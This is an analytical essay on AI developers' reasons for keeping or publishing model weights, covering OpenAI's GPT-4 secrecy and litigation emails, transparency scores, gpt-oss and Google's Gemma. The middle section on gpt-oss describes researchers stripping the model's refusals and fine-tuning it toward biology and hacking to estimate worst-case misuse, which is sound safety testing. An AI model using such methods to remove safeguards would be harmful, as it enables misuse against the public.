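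Some critics argued that secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to guess where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to its secrets as a business, but asked how outside researchers could propose fixes. Sutskever granted that more people studying the models would be good, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. That access partly answers Falcon's question, since researchers can find many faults through an API, but it does not meet Schmidt's objection because it does not reveal the training data.

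### The emails of January 2016

Vincent also asked why OpenAI, which had promised at its founding to collaborate freely, no longer shared its research. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said, and predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in January 2025, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was on the wrong side of history on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

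Emails from OpenAI's first weeks suggest that Sutskever had expected the company to become less open all along, although his answer suggests a change of mind. The emails became public because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, wrote to Musk to object to interviews in which OpenAI's founders praised open-source AI. Hassabis called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to a blog post that explained why. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exchange as Exhibit No. 516, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has the full text.

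Sutskever replied within the hour with a summary of the blog post's argument. If AI at some point improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

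OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and would not open its API for more than four years, so this safety argument can't have been an excuse for protecting a product. The same concern appears in bylaws Altman proposed in November 2015, which would have required the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI was therefore prepared to state its reservation in public, if only when asked.

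However, the argument does not fit GPT-4 very well. Sutskever was worried that someone with huge resources would use OpenAI's science to build a dangerous AI. That is a reason to hide methods from large companies and states, but less a reason to keep a finished model from spammers, which was OpenAI's concern in 2019. The argument also applied only when AI was close, and in 2023 Sutskever said that models had not yet reached the level at which safety would be the deciding factor.

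In a parenthesis at the end of his email, Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was competing for researchers against companies that could pay far more, and academics like to publish. Musk had written a few weeks earlier that the whole point of the press release announcing OpenAI was to attract top talent. So the founders were open at least partly to hire people, and they expected to need that openness for only a few years.

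OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in its response to Musk's lawsuit, a post that listed Sutskever, Altman and Brockman among its authors. They used it to show that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email is good evidence of that, but their quotation breaks off, with an ellipsis, just before the parenthesis about recruitment. OpenAI released the emails with the post, and commentators soon noticed the recruitment motive. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* called the company's openness more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source.

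OpenAI wrote the post as a legal defence and did not try to explain GPT-4 in it. Nor did it respond directly to the allegation in Musk's suit, reported by The Decoder, that it had kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons and not for safety. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer raised the "Yup" with Musk and asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own most advanced models. Musk said that it had not but would, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, so the verdict is not evidence of why it closed GPT-4.

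### Rivals, in private

OpenAI's leaders were discussing competition as a reason for secrecy long before they gave it in public. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left for Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, saying he agreed (The Verge lists the email as Exhibit No. 749). They had read the argument more than a year before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, though the email doesn't show that they accepted it. Musk had already raised the prospect of a state as the rival in July 2017, when he wrote to them that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was perhaps another reason to change course.

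Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 came with "a copy of GPT-3" for use in Microsoft's own products, according to a private text message from Altman to Musk in October 2020 (Exhibit No. 105). Altman explained that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without many billions of dollars. Musk advised him not to be, or at least not to appear, hypocritical, and suggested changing OpenAI's name.

In 2022 competition briefly became a reason for OpenAI to release a model. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was becoming popular with programmers. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open source. He wanted to build a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for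 new efforts to get funded".

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison published this passage in July 2026. Willison (2026) attributes it to the evidence in Musk v. Altman but gives no exhibit number, so it is less well sourced than the 2016 email. Heath found supporting messages in the unsealed evidence and published them in The Verge. In one from 2022, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied that the company should get its technology to as many developers as possible, which would help it set standards, keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks just because Stability AI was about to release a similar model.

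Giving a model away can hurt rivals by discouraging their investors. A startup that plans to sell a model as good as GPT-3 looks like a poor investment if anyone can download one for free. OpenAI would have lost some GPT-3 sales too, but it had a better model on the way. Former board member Helen Toner testified that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer. OpenAI could therefore have given away a model as capable as GPT-3, which competitors were about to match, and charged for GPT-4.

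The same month, OpenAI's leaders were also trying to restrict rivals' funding more directly. Heath quotes an exchange in which Altman said OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a soft promise not to back competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy shares on that condition. This suggests that the line about funding in Altman's email was more than a passing remark.

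A more charitable reading is that Altman may have sincerely seen depriving new AI companies of funding as a safety measure, since someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might want fewer companies to build it. But his proposal is hard to reconcile with the misuse reason. In 2020 OpenAI had said it was safer to keep access to its models adjustable, and now Altman was proposing to publish a model of about the same ability. He could have argued that the marginal risk was low because others had already released models of GPT-3's size, but the passage Willison quotes mentions competitors and not misuse.

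OpenAI does not seem to have carried out the plan. It published no more language-model weights until gpt-oss in 2025. The email is still useful for judging stated reasons, because it shows that a company can publish weights for the same motive that leads it to withhold them. In October 2022, OpenAI's leaders saw both as ways of staying ahead, although people often take open weights as a sign of public spirit and closed weights as a sign of greed.

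These documents don't establish why OpenAI closed GPT-4. The 2016 email was about AI far more powerful than GPT-4, and the 2022 email was about a weaker model that OpenAI meant to give away. Lawyers on each side also chose the exhibits that helped their case, and journalists then chose the most striking ones. A memo weighing the risks of releasing GPT-4's weights could exist that neither side had much reason to use. The best evidence is still what Sutskever said publicly at the time, and the emails make it more believable because they show that OpenAI's leaders had worried privately about rivals for years.

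### What a danger in the weights would not explain

If developers withheld their weights only because the weights were dangerous, they could still be open about most other things. Knowing what a developer paid for licensed data, or how it instructed the people who labelled the data, would not help a criminal misuse the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies disclose such information. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, one point each, covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

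The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

| Developers | Weights of main model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
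| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open | 81 |
| Writer | Closed | Low 70s |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Closed | About 40 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Open | 30 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | Closed | 15 |

(The figures for Writer and for the group that includes OpenAI follow from averages that Wan and colleagues give for larger groups.)

Closed developers withhold a lot of information that a danger in the weights would not explain. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do too. When they were scored for transparency, they still published the weights of their main models, yet their average score was lower than that of the four large American companies that did not. They can't have withheld the other information to keep a dangerous model from being misused, because they had already released the model to everyone. Competition and the fear of copyright suits are likelier explanations, and both apply equally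 to OpenAI.

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, shows that a company can withhold its weights and still disclose most of what the index asks about. This doesn't prove that OpenAI could do the same with as little harm to its business. Writer does not compete at the frontier, and Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were consistently more open than the others.

Safety concerns might also explain more of the secrecy than these scores suggest. In 2023 Sutskever expected that limiting information about how OpenAI made its models would one day be important for safety, because others could use that information to build dangerous ones. That could justify hiding training methods and perhaps the amount of computing power. A rival who knows the hardware can also estimate computing power from energy use. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon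 emissions in 2024 and stopped in 2025, although anyone could download its model. The index gives a point for each disclosure whether or not it would help a competitor or an attacker, so readers can't infer a developer's motive from a low total.

The fall since 2024 is also weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators for 2025, adding new ones about how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Rankings within a single year avoid the problem of changed indicators. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, OpenAI came second in 2023, the year it released GPT-4, and second to last in 2025. Meta, which had published its weights throughout,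 fell from first to last.

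## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing whether weights are safe to publish

OpenAI published no new language-model weights for almost six years after GPT-2, although it did publish the weights of other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. In early 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. OpenAI (2024) answered that March that open weights and hosted access were both useful, and that the best American AI industry would have both.

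OpenAI's best evidence for hosted access came from its own service. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware. This is true, but it doesn't show how much harm OpenAI prevented. In the same comment, OpenAI wrote that the lack of such controls on open models had "limited consequences" for the time being, because it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky. By that rating, misuse was not yet a strong reason to withhold GPT-4, which fits what Sutskever had said the year before.

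OpenAI also explained to the government why it had sold access to GPT-3, quoting two of the reasons it had given in 2020, revenue and control over misuse. It left out the third, that large models cost too much for most people to run. The omission may mean little, since OpenAI did say it had "several motivations", and the third reason was weaker by 2024, when cloud companies were hosting open models for customers who lacked the hardware. But only the third reason presented the API as a service to small businesses, so the account OpenAI gave the government was simpler than the one it gave in 2020.

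In the comment, OpenAI wrote that open weights let academics study the insides of models, let people run models on their own devices, and let users modify models creatively. It added that many companies publish weights to help their brand, recruit staff, and benefit from outside developers' improvements. In 2016, Sutskever had privately given recruitment as the motive for OpenAI's own early openness.

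OpenAI then proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test them for catastrophic risks before any release, open or hosted, and that cheaper models should be exempt. Under the proposal, developers planning to publish the weights should test what a malicious party could feasibly turn the model into, including by fine-tuning. If the model proved dangerous, the developer could not rely on safeguards that users can remove, and might have to wait while others strengthened society's defences. These defences could be strengthened by, for instance, giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model or improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

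OpenAI compared such a wait to responsible disclosure, as it had with GPT-2. The comparison was better this time because OpenAI could name people who would fix the problems.

### The release of August 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open model that could reason through hard problems at a much lower cost than its American rivals. Altman made his remark about the wrong side of history later that month, to Reddit users. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that changing its strategy was not the highest priority. Two months later he announced that an open model was coming, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. DeepSeek's success seems to have prompted the change of mind, and Altman did not cite any new finding about safety.

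On 11 July, about a week before the planned release, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was delaying the models to run more safety tests, because weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI published them on 5 August, roughly three weeks late.

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger one performs close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time. OpenAI had compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. OpenAI also disclosed that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, the kind of figure it had refused to give for GPT-4.

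OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing were largely political. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), it wrote that open models would spread access to AI and would suit governments that cannot send data abroad. It also wrote that the country whose models the world adopts will shape global standards, and that good American open models would encourage "swing states" to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. Competition with rival states is usually given as a reason to withhold weights, and in 2017 Musk had warned that China would do anything to obtain OpenAI's work. OpenAI now used that competition as a reason to publish, so that other countries would adopt its models instead of China's. A company can hold both views if it does not publish its best weights.

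The gpt-oss models were not OpenAI's best, and the company seems to have taken care that they would reveal little about its better ones. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on X that OpenAI had built them only from publicly known components, so that the release would leak no intellectual property. Aleksa Gordic, a former DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best a company could do if it wanted to be useful to the public without endangering its core business. The release, which came two days before GPT-5, also resembled Altman's October 2022 plan to give away one model and charge for a better one.

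OpenAI declined to compare the general abilities of gpt-oss with those of Chinese open models, and told reporters that others could do so. But it did compare gpt-oss with three Chinese models in its safety tests, because the release would look safer if those models did well.

### What OpenAI tested

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI can still sell access to a High model if its safeguards are strong enough. Since attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, a High rating comes close to ruling out publication.

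Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers objected that this measures only the model as released, which an attacker can change. They therefore altered gpt-oss themselves, assuming an attacker with a skilled team and a budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one like it from scratch. They first removed almost all of the model's refusals without harming its other abilities. Then they used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They did not publish the altered models.

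Using a well-funded team of experts to test for a threshold about novices makes sense because novices can download models that experts have altered.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in biology and hacking, so a score below o3's was reassuring. In the table, "every model" means the altered gpt-oss and the models OpenAI compared with it on that test.

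| Biology test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Every model was below the human score |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Every model was below the human score, but gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile), 80% (experts' consensus) | Every model was between the two human scores |
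| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Every model was above the human score, and o3 was highest |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% (expert) | The altered gpt-oss was above the human score and level with the other open models |

The altered model was thus strong on questions that someone could answer from reading but weak at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. According to OpenAI, that weakness kept it short of the High indicators. An outside reviewer had recommended dropping the published-procedures test from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it but also had experts write the test on unpublished procedures, and the model fell short on both.

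In the researchers' comparison, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 only on a test of practical knowledge, by one point. The model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

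OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, hoping the model would know less about the subject, but this had little effect. Missing knowledge would have been a valuable safeguard because an attacker can't restore it as easily as they can remove refusals. After the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, the two models did about equally well on biology, even though OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's training data in this way.

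On professional-level hacking challenges, in which the model must break into a small prepared system, the altered gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3, and the extra training had not clearly improved it. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three quarters of them. A patient attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a monitored live system. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero without help. The models failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

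The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests, so refusals gave no protection against this kind of misuse, and removing them could not make the model more dangerous on these tasks. Hosted models rely instead on monitoring by the company, which is how OpenAI caught the hackers it described to the NTIA.

### How much the tests can bear

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. This is more outside scrutiny than developers usually invite, but the reviewers checked how OpenAI ran the tests, and OpenAI alone decided whether to publish the weights.

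OpenAI's researchers acknowledged several limits to their tests. Most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and better tools might have improved the model's performance. The researchers altered only their own model, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it should, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk.

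A more serious problem is that the researchers measured what the best methods of mid-2025 could extract from the weights, but people will still have the weights when the methods improve. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger's related warning to the Canadian House of Commons that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For gpt-oss the worry is modest, because a model that scores zero on simulated networks would have to improve a lot to reach the threshold. It would matter much more for a model just under the threshold.

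OpenAI used this evidence to answer two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, but attributed only the first conclusion to the group. It did not ask whether the release would significantly advance open models' hacking skills, and compared the altered model's hacking skills only with those of o3.

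### The implied rule

OpenAI never turned these two answers into a formal rule, and its researchers wrote only that the results contributed to the decision. But the two questions imply one. Let C be the ability of the model after a skilled attacker has altered it, H the High threshold, B the ability of the best open model already available, and d the largest addition that OpenAI would call insignificant. OpenAI may publish the weights if

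C < H and C ≤ B + d.

The first condition limits absolute risk and the second limits marginal risk. OpenAI has not given a number for d.

The second condition loosens whenever a rival publishes a better model. Suppose High begins at 80 on some scale, the best open model scores 60, and d is 5. OpenAI may then publish a model that scores up to 65. If a rival publishes one that scores 72, the limit rises to 77. Once the best open model scores 75, the second condition permits everything below High and so adds no restriction to the first. If the best open model scores 85, the first condition still requires OpenAI to withhold a model that scores 82, although anyone can already download a better one.

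OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which the altered model generally outperformed. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba and Moonshot published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. OpenAI wrote that these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the state of the art. It might have accepted a lead of 3 to 5 points over R1 anyway. But the conclusion it published depended on the two Chinese companies' new models, so the delay for safety work made the release easier to justify partly by giving rivals time to catch up.

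This result is reasonable if marginal risk is what matters, since the later release did add less. But OpenAI's researchers warned that small additions could accumulate, and said that developers should therefore also look at absolute risk. The threshold H in the rule limits this accumulation for OpenAI, but not for developers who have no such threshold.

OpenAI also set the High threshold itself and decides which dangers it covers. Its comment to the NTIA listed persuasion tailored to individuals among the risks its framework tracked. By August 2025 the framework tracked only three: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The gpt-oss test therefore did not cover the fake news and spam that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 gave it some grounds for leaving them out. Still, a model could be far better than gpt-oss at running a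 fake political movement and meet both of the test's conditions.

### Which models would pass

OpenAI's leading models already failed the first condition when it published gpt-oss. It had treated ChatGPT agent, released that July, as High in biology, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August. GPT-6 Astra fails by a wider margin. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking. Withholding these models is consistent with both the misuse reason and OpenAI's own test.

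It is harder to say where o3 belongs. OpenAI judged it to be below High without giving it the extra training in biology and hacking that gpt-oss received, so its worst case is unknown. It might also have failed the second condition, because in August 2025 it was ahead of the open models on most of the tests.

The most telling case is o4-mini. It was about as capable as gpt-oss-120b in general and, with its refusals removed, in biology. OpenAI had even run some tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of it before releasing gpt-oss. o4-mini would therefore probably have passed both conditions, yet OpenAI withheld its weights. It may have been somewhat riskier than gpt-oss because it could interpret images. gpt-oss could not, which OpenAI considered a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory. But this difference seems too small to explain the whole decision, and commercial secrecy is a better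 explanation. If Patel was right, OpenAI designed gpt-oss from the start to contain nothing proprietary, but it had no reason to design a commercial product like o4-mini that way.

This suggests that OpenAI uses the rule to judge whether a model is safe to publish, and that whether it wants to publish the model depends on something else. A developer is free to work this way, but it can't then cite misuse to explain every model it withholds.

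Later small models are difficult to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as smaller, more affordable versions of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained both with methods similar to Astra's, and they may well be above the High threshold. The researchers who tested gpt-oss had predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They thought that continuing to release weights safely would then probably require weights that resist harmful fine-tuning, or a society better protected against the results.

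OpenAI does not appear to have published a more capable successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. Its gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025, was a version of the same two models fine-tuned to check text against a content policy. The releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 included new versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, OpenAI's August 2026 report on the speed of its own computer chip, still used gpt-oss-120b as a test case. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI had published no successor, since a public model is a natural choice for measurements that others may want to check.

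The second condition probably did not prevent a successor. James Zhang notes that by December 2025 DeepSeek had published V3.2-Speciale, which scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Those tests do not measure ability in biology, but if the two have improved roughly together, the baseline is now far above gpt-oss. OpenAI could then publish a considerably better model without adding much to it, provided that the model stayed below High. OpenAI may have found that any open model good enough to attract users would reach High, or it may have had other priorities.

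### Altman on models behind the frontier

In an October 2026 interview with *Decoded*, a POLITICO newsletter and podcast, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people "having the agency", according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI.

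Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, has more on regulation. Altman wanted limits and mandatory tests only for frontier models, and he opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some harm followed. He presented this as a major difference from Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson told POLITICO that Anthropic's proposed rules also covered only frontier models. Altman had asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency to license the most powerful AI, so his view of which models should need licences had not obviously changed.

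He also warned that people might lose control of AI, or that a few companies or one superpower might end up with all of it in the name of safety. He called it unacceptable for a single laboratory to keep the technology and hand out the benefits. OpenAI's own practice is closer to this than Altman suggested. It lets a huge number of people use its models, but it keeps the weights of the best ones and can change or withdraw the service at any time. It can't do that to a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, so people who have one have a kind of agency that ChatGPT subscribers lack.

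Altman was talking about what the law should require, and opposing licences for old models doesn't commit him to publishing any. But he judged models by their distance from the frontier, while OpenAI's researchers judged gpt-oss by what an attacker could do with it. The two standards lead to different conclusions about a model such as GPT-5. By October 2026 it was a generation old, so on Altman's view its developer should need no licence. But OpenAI had treated it as High in biology, and the arrival of GPT-6 did not make it any less able to help a novice with a pathogen. If that help could lead to a catastrophe, Altman's exception for the worst risks should cover old models too. Otherwise, misuse is a poor reason for OpenAI to withhold GPT-5's weights.

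## Google DeepMind: open Gemma, closed Gemini and the AlphaFold 3 dispute

Google sells access to its strongest models, called Gemini, and routinely publishes the weights of smaller ones, called Gemma. OpenAI did the same once, with gpt-oss. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds both Gemini and Gemma. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, developers have downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times since the first release in February 2024 and have made more than 100,000 variants. Google also signed the open letter on open weights of July 2026.

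Gemma 4, launched on 2 April in four sizes, was still Google's newest general-purpose open family in December 2026. The smallest runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, is meant for workstations (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemma 4*, 2026). In June, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a version for laptops. The most recent addition is CellGemma, a specialised model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. Razzaq (2026) covered its release in the first days of December. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the closed model of that name on 28 October as Google's strongest. Google released another closed model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November.

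Google says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, its leading closed model family at the time. Google is apparently willing to reveal some of its methods through the models it gives away. OpenAI seems to have been more guarded with gpt-oss.

### Hassabis's one-year lag

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Elon Musk in 2016 that open-source AI was dangerous. His position was more moderate by 2024. In an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast dated 14 August (Metacast, *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, 2024), he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that openness was almost always good, and pointed to research that Google had published, including the Transformer and AlphaFold. He made an exception for dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and counted artificial general intelligence as an example. He argued that good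 scientists should be able to use such technology but bad actors should not.

Publishing weights gives both groups access, and Hassabis called publication "a one-way door". He thought open models were acceptable for the time being, but expected them to become dangerous in two to four years, or once models became more agentic (better at carrying out long tasks on their own). He tentatively proposed that laboratories publish only models about a year behind the frontier. He said DeepMind would probably do this and was roughly doing it already with Gemma.

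During a one-year lag, the developer can watch what people do with a hosted model of the same ability, and others can prepare defences. But a lag only postpones the danger. If a closed model first became able to help a novice make a pathogen in January 2027, a one-year lag would allow anyone to publish an equally able model in January 2028, whether or not the companies that sell synthetic DNA had improved their screening by then. Altman's proposal to exempt models a generation or two behind has the same weakness. A lag therefore needs a capability ceiling as well, such as the High threshold in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

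Hassabis's forecast also makes Gemma 4 slightly awkward. The earliest date in his two-to-four-year range was August 2026, four months after Google launched Gemma 4 as a family "purpose-built for advanced reasoning and agentic workflows". Google had also replaced its earlier Gemma licence, which listed forbidden uses, with the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list. The old terms probably would not have stopped criminals, but Google was loosening them just as its open models became more agentic.

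### How far behind is Gemma?

One way to measure Gemma's lag behind Gemini is to find the Gemini model with the closest score on the same test. The table does this for the largest Gemma 3 model, released on 12 March 2025, and the largest Gemma 4 model, using Google's own scores. The Gemma scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* and the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*.

| Open model | Test | Score | Closest Gemini model | Lag |
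|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 67.6% | 1.5 Pro, May 2024 version (69.0%) | 10 months or more |
| Gemma 3 27B | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 1.5 Pro, May 2024 version (46.2%) | 10 months or more |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPQA Diamond | 84.3% | 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version (84.0%) | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 76.9% | Between 2.5 Pro, June 2025 (68.0%), and 3 Pro, November 2025 (81.0%) | 4 to 10 months |
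| Gemma 4 31B | τ2-bench, retail (using software tools to serve a shop's customers) | 86.4% | 3 Pro, November 2025 (about 85%) | Under 5 months |

On written science questions, the lag is very close to the year Hassabis suggested. It is much shorter on τ2-bench, the one test of agentic work here, where Gemma 3 had scored only 6.6%. Hassabis had expected agentic ability to make open models dangerous, so if the lag were a safety measure, it should be longest on that test.

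However, the match on τ2-bench is weak evidence. Strong models get similar scores near the top of a benchmark, and retail customer service is a narrow kind of agentic work. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, well above Gemma 4, so the two were not equally capable overall. A small model can also do well on the kind of task its developer trained it for and still fail at longer or less familiar ones.

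The lag also grows between Gemma releases. Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still listed Gemma 4 as the current family in late November 2026, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was 20 months old and Gemini 3 Pro was just over a year old. A one-year schedule would have allowed Google to publish an open model as good as Gemini 3 Pro that month, but it does not appear to have done so. A year looks more like a rough description of Google's past practice than a rule it follows.

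The Next Web reported that on the day Gemma 4 came out, its largest version ranked third among open models on Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. Two higher-rated open models from other developers were already available, so by that measure Google added little to what anyone could download, and would have added little even with a lag of three months.

### What Google's safety framework allows

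Google does not seem to have written the lag into any published rule. Such a rule would naturally belong in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks. Version 3.1 is dated 17 April 2026, two weeks after Gemma 4 was released, and Rijo (2026) confirmed in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest edition in late September.

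The framework centers on what Google calls critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before outsiders can use it. It says only that it "may" check whether models behind the frontier need a full assessment. Gemma models are usually behind the frontier, so the policy does not clearly require Google to run its full tests on the models whose weights it plans to publish, though it may well do so anyway.

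Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that theft matters because access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", the same reason that other developers give for not publishing theirs. In its 2026 framework, Google makes the point about release and tampering together. Like Anthropic in its security standards, Google recommends stronger protection for more dangerous models, and it uses levels that the research organisation RAND devised. Google added a "Level 2+", which builds on RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock response teams.

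| What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help groups with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences are hard to build, but these groups are unlikely to be very capable thieves |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the weights, but automated defences can respond, so more security is probably not worth what it costs in innovation |
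| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
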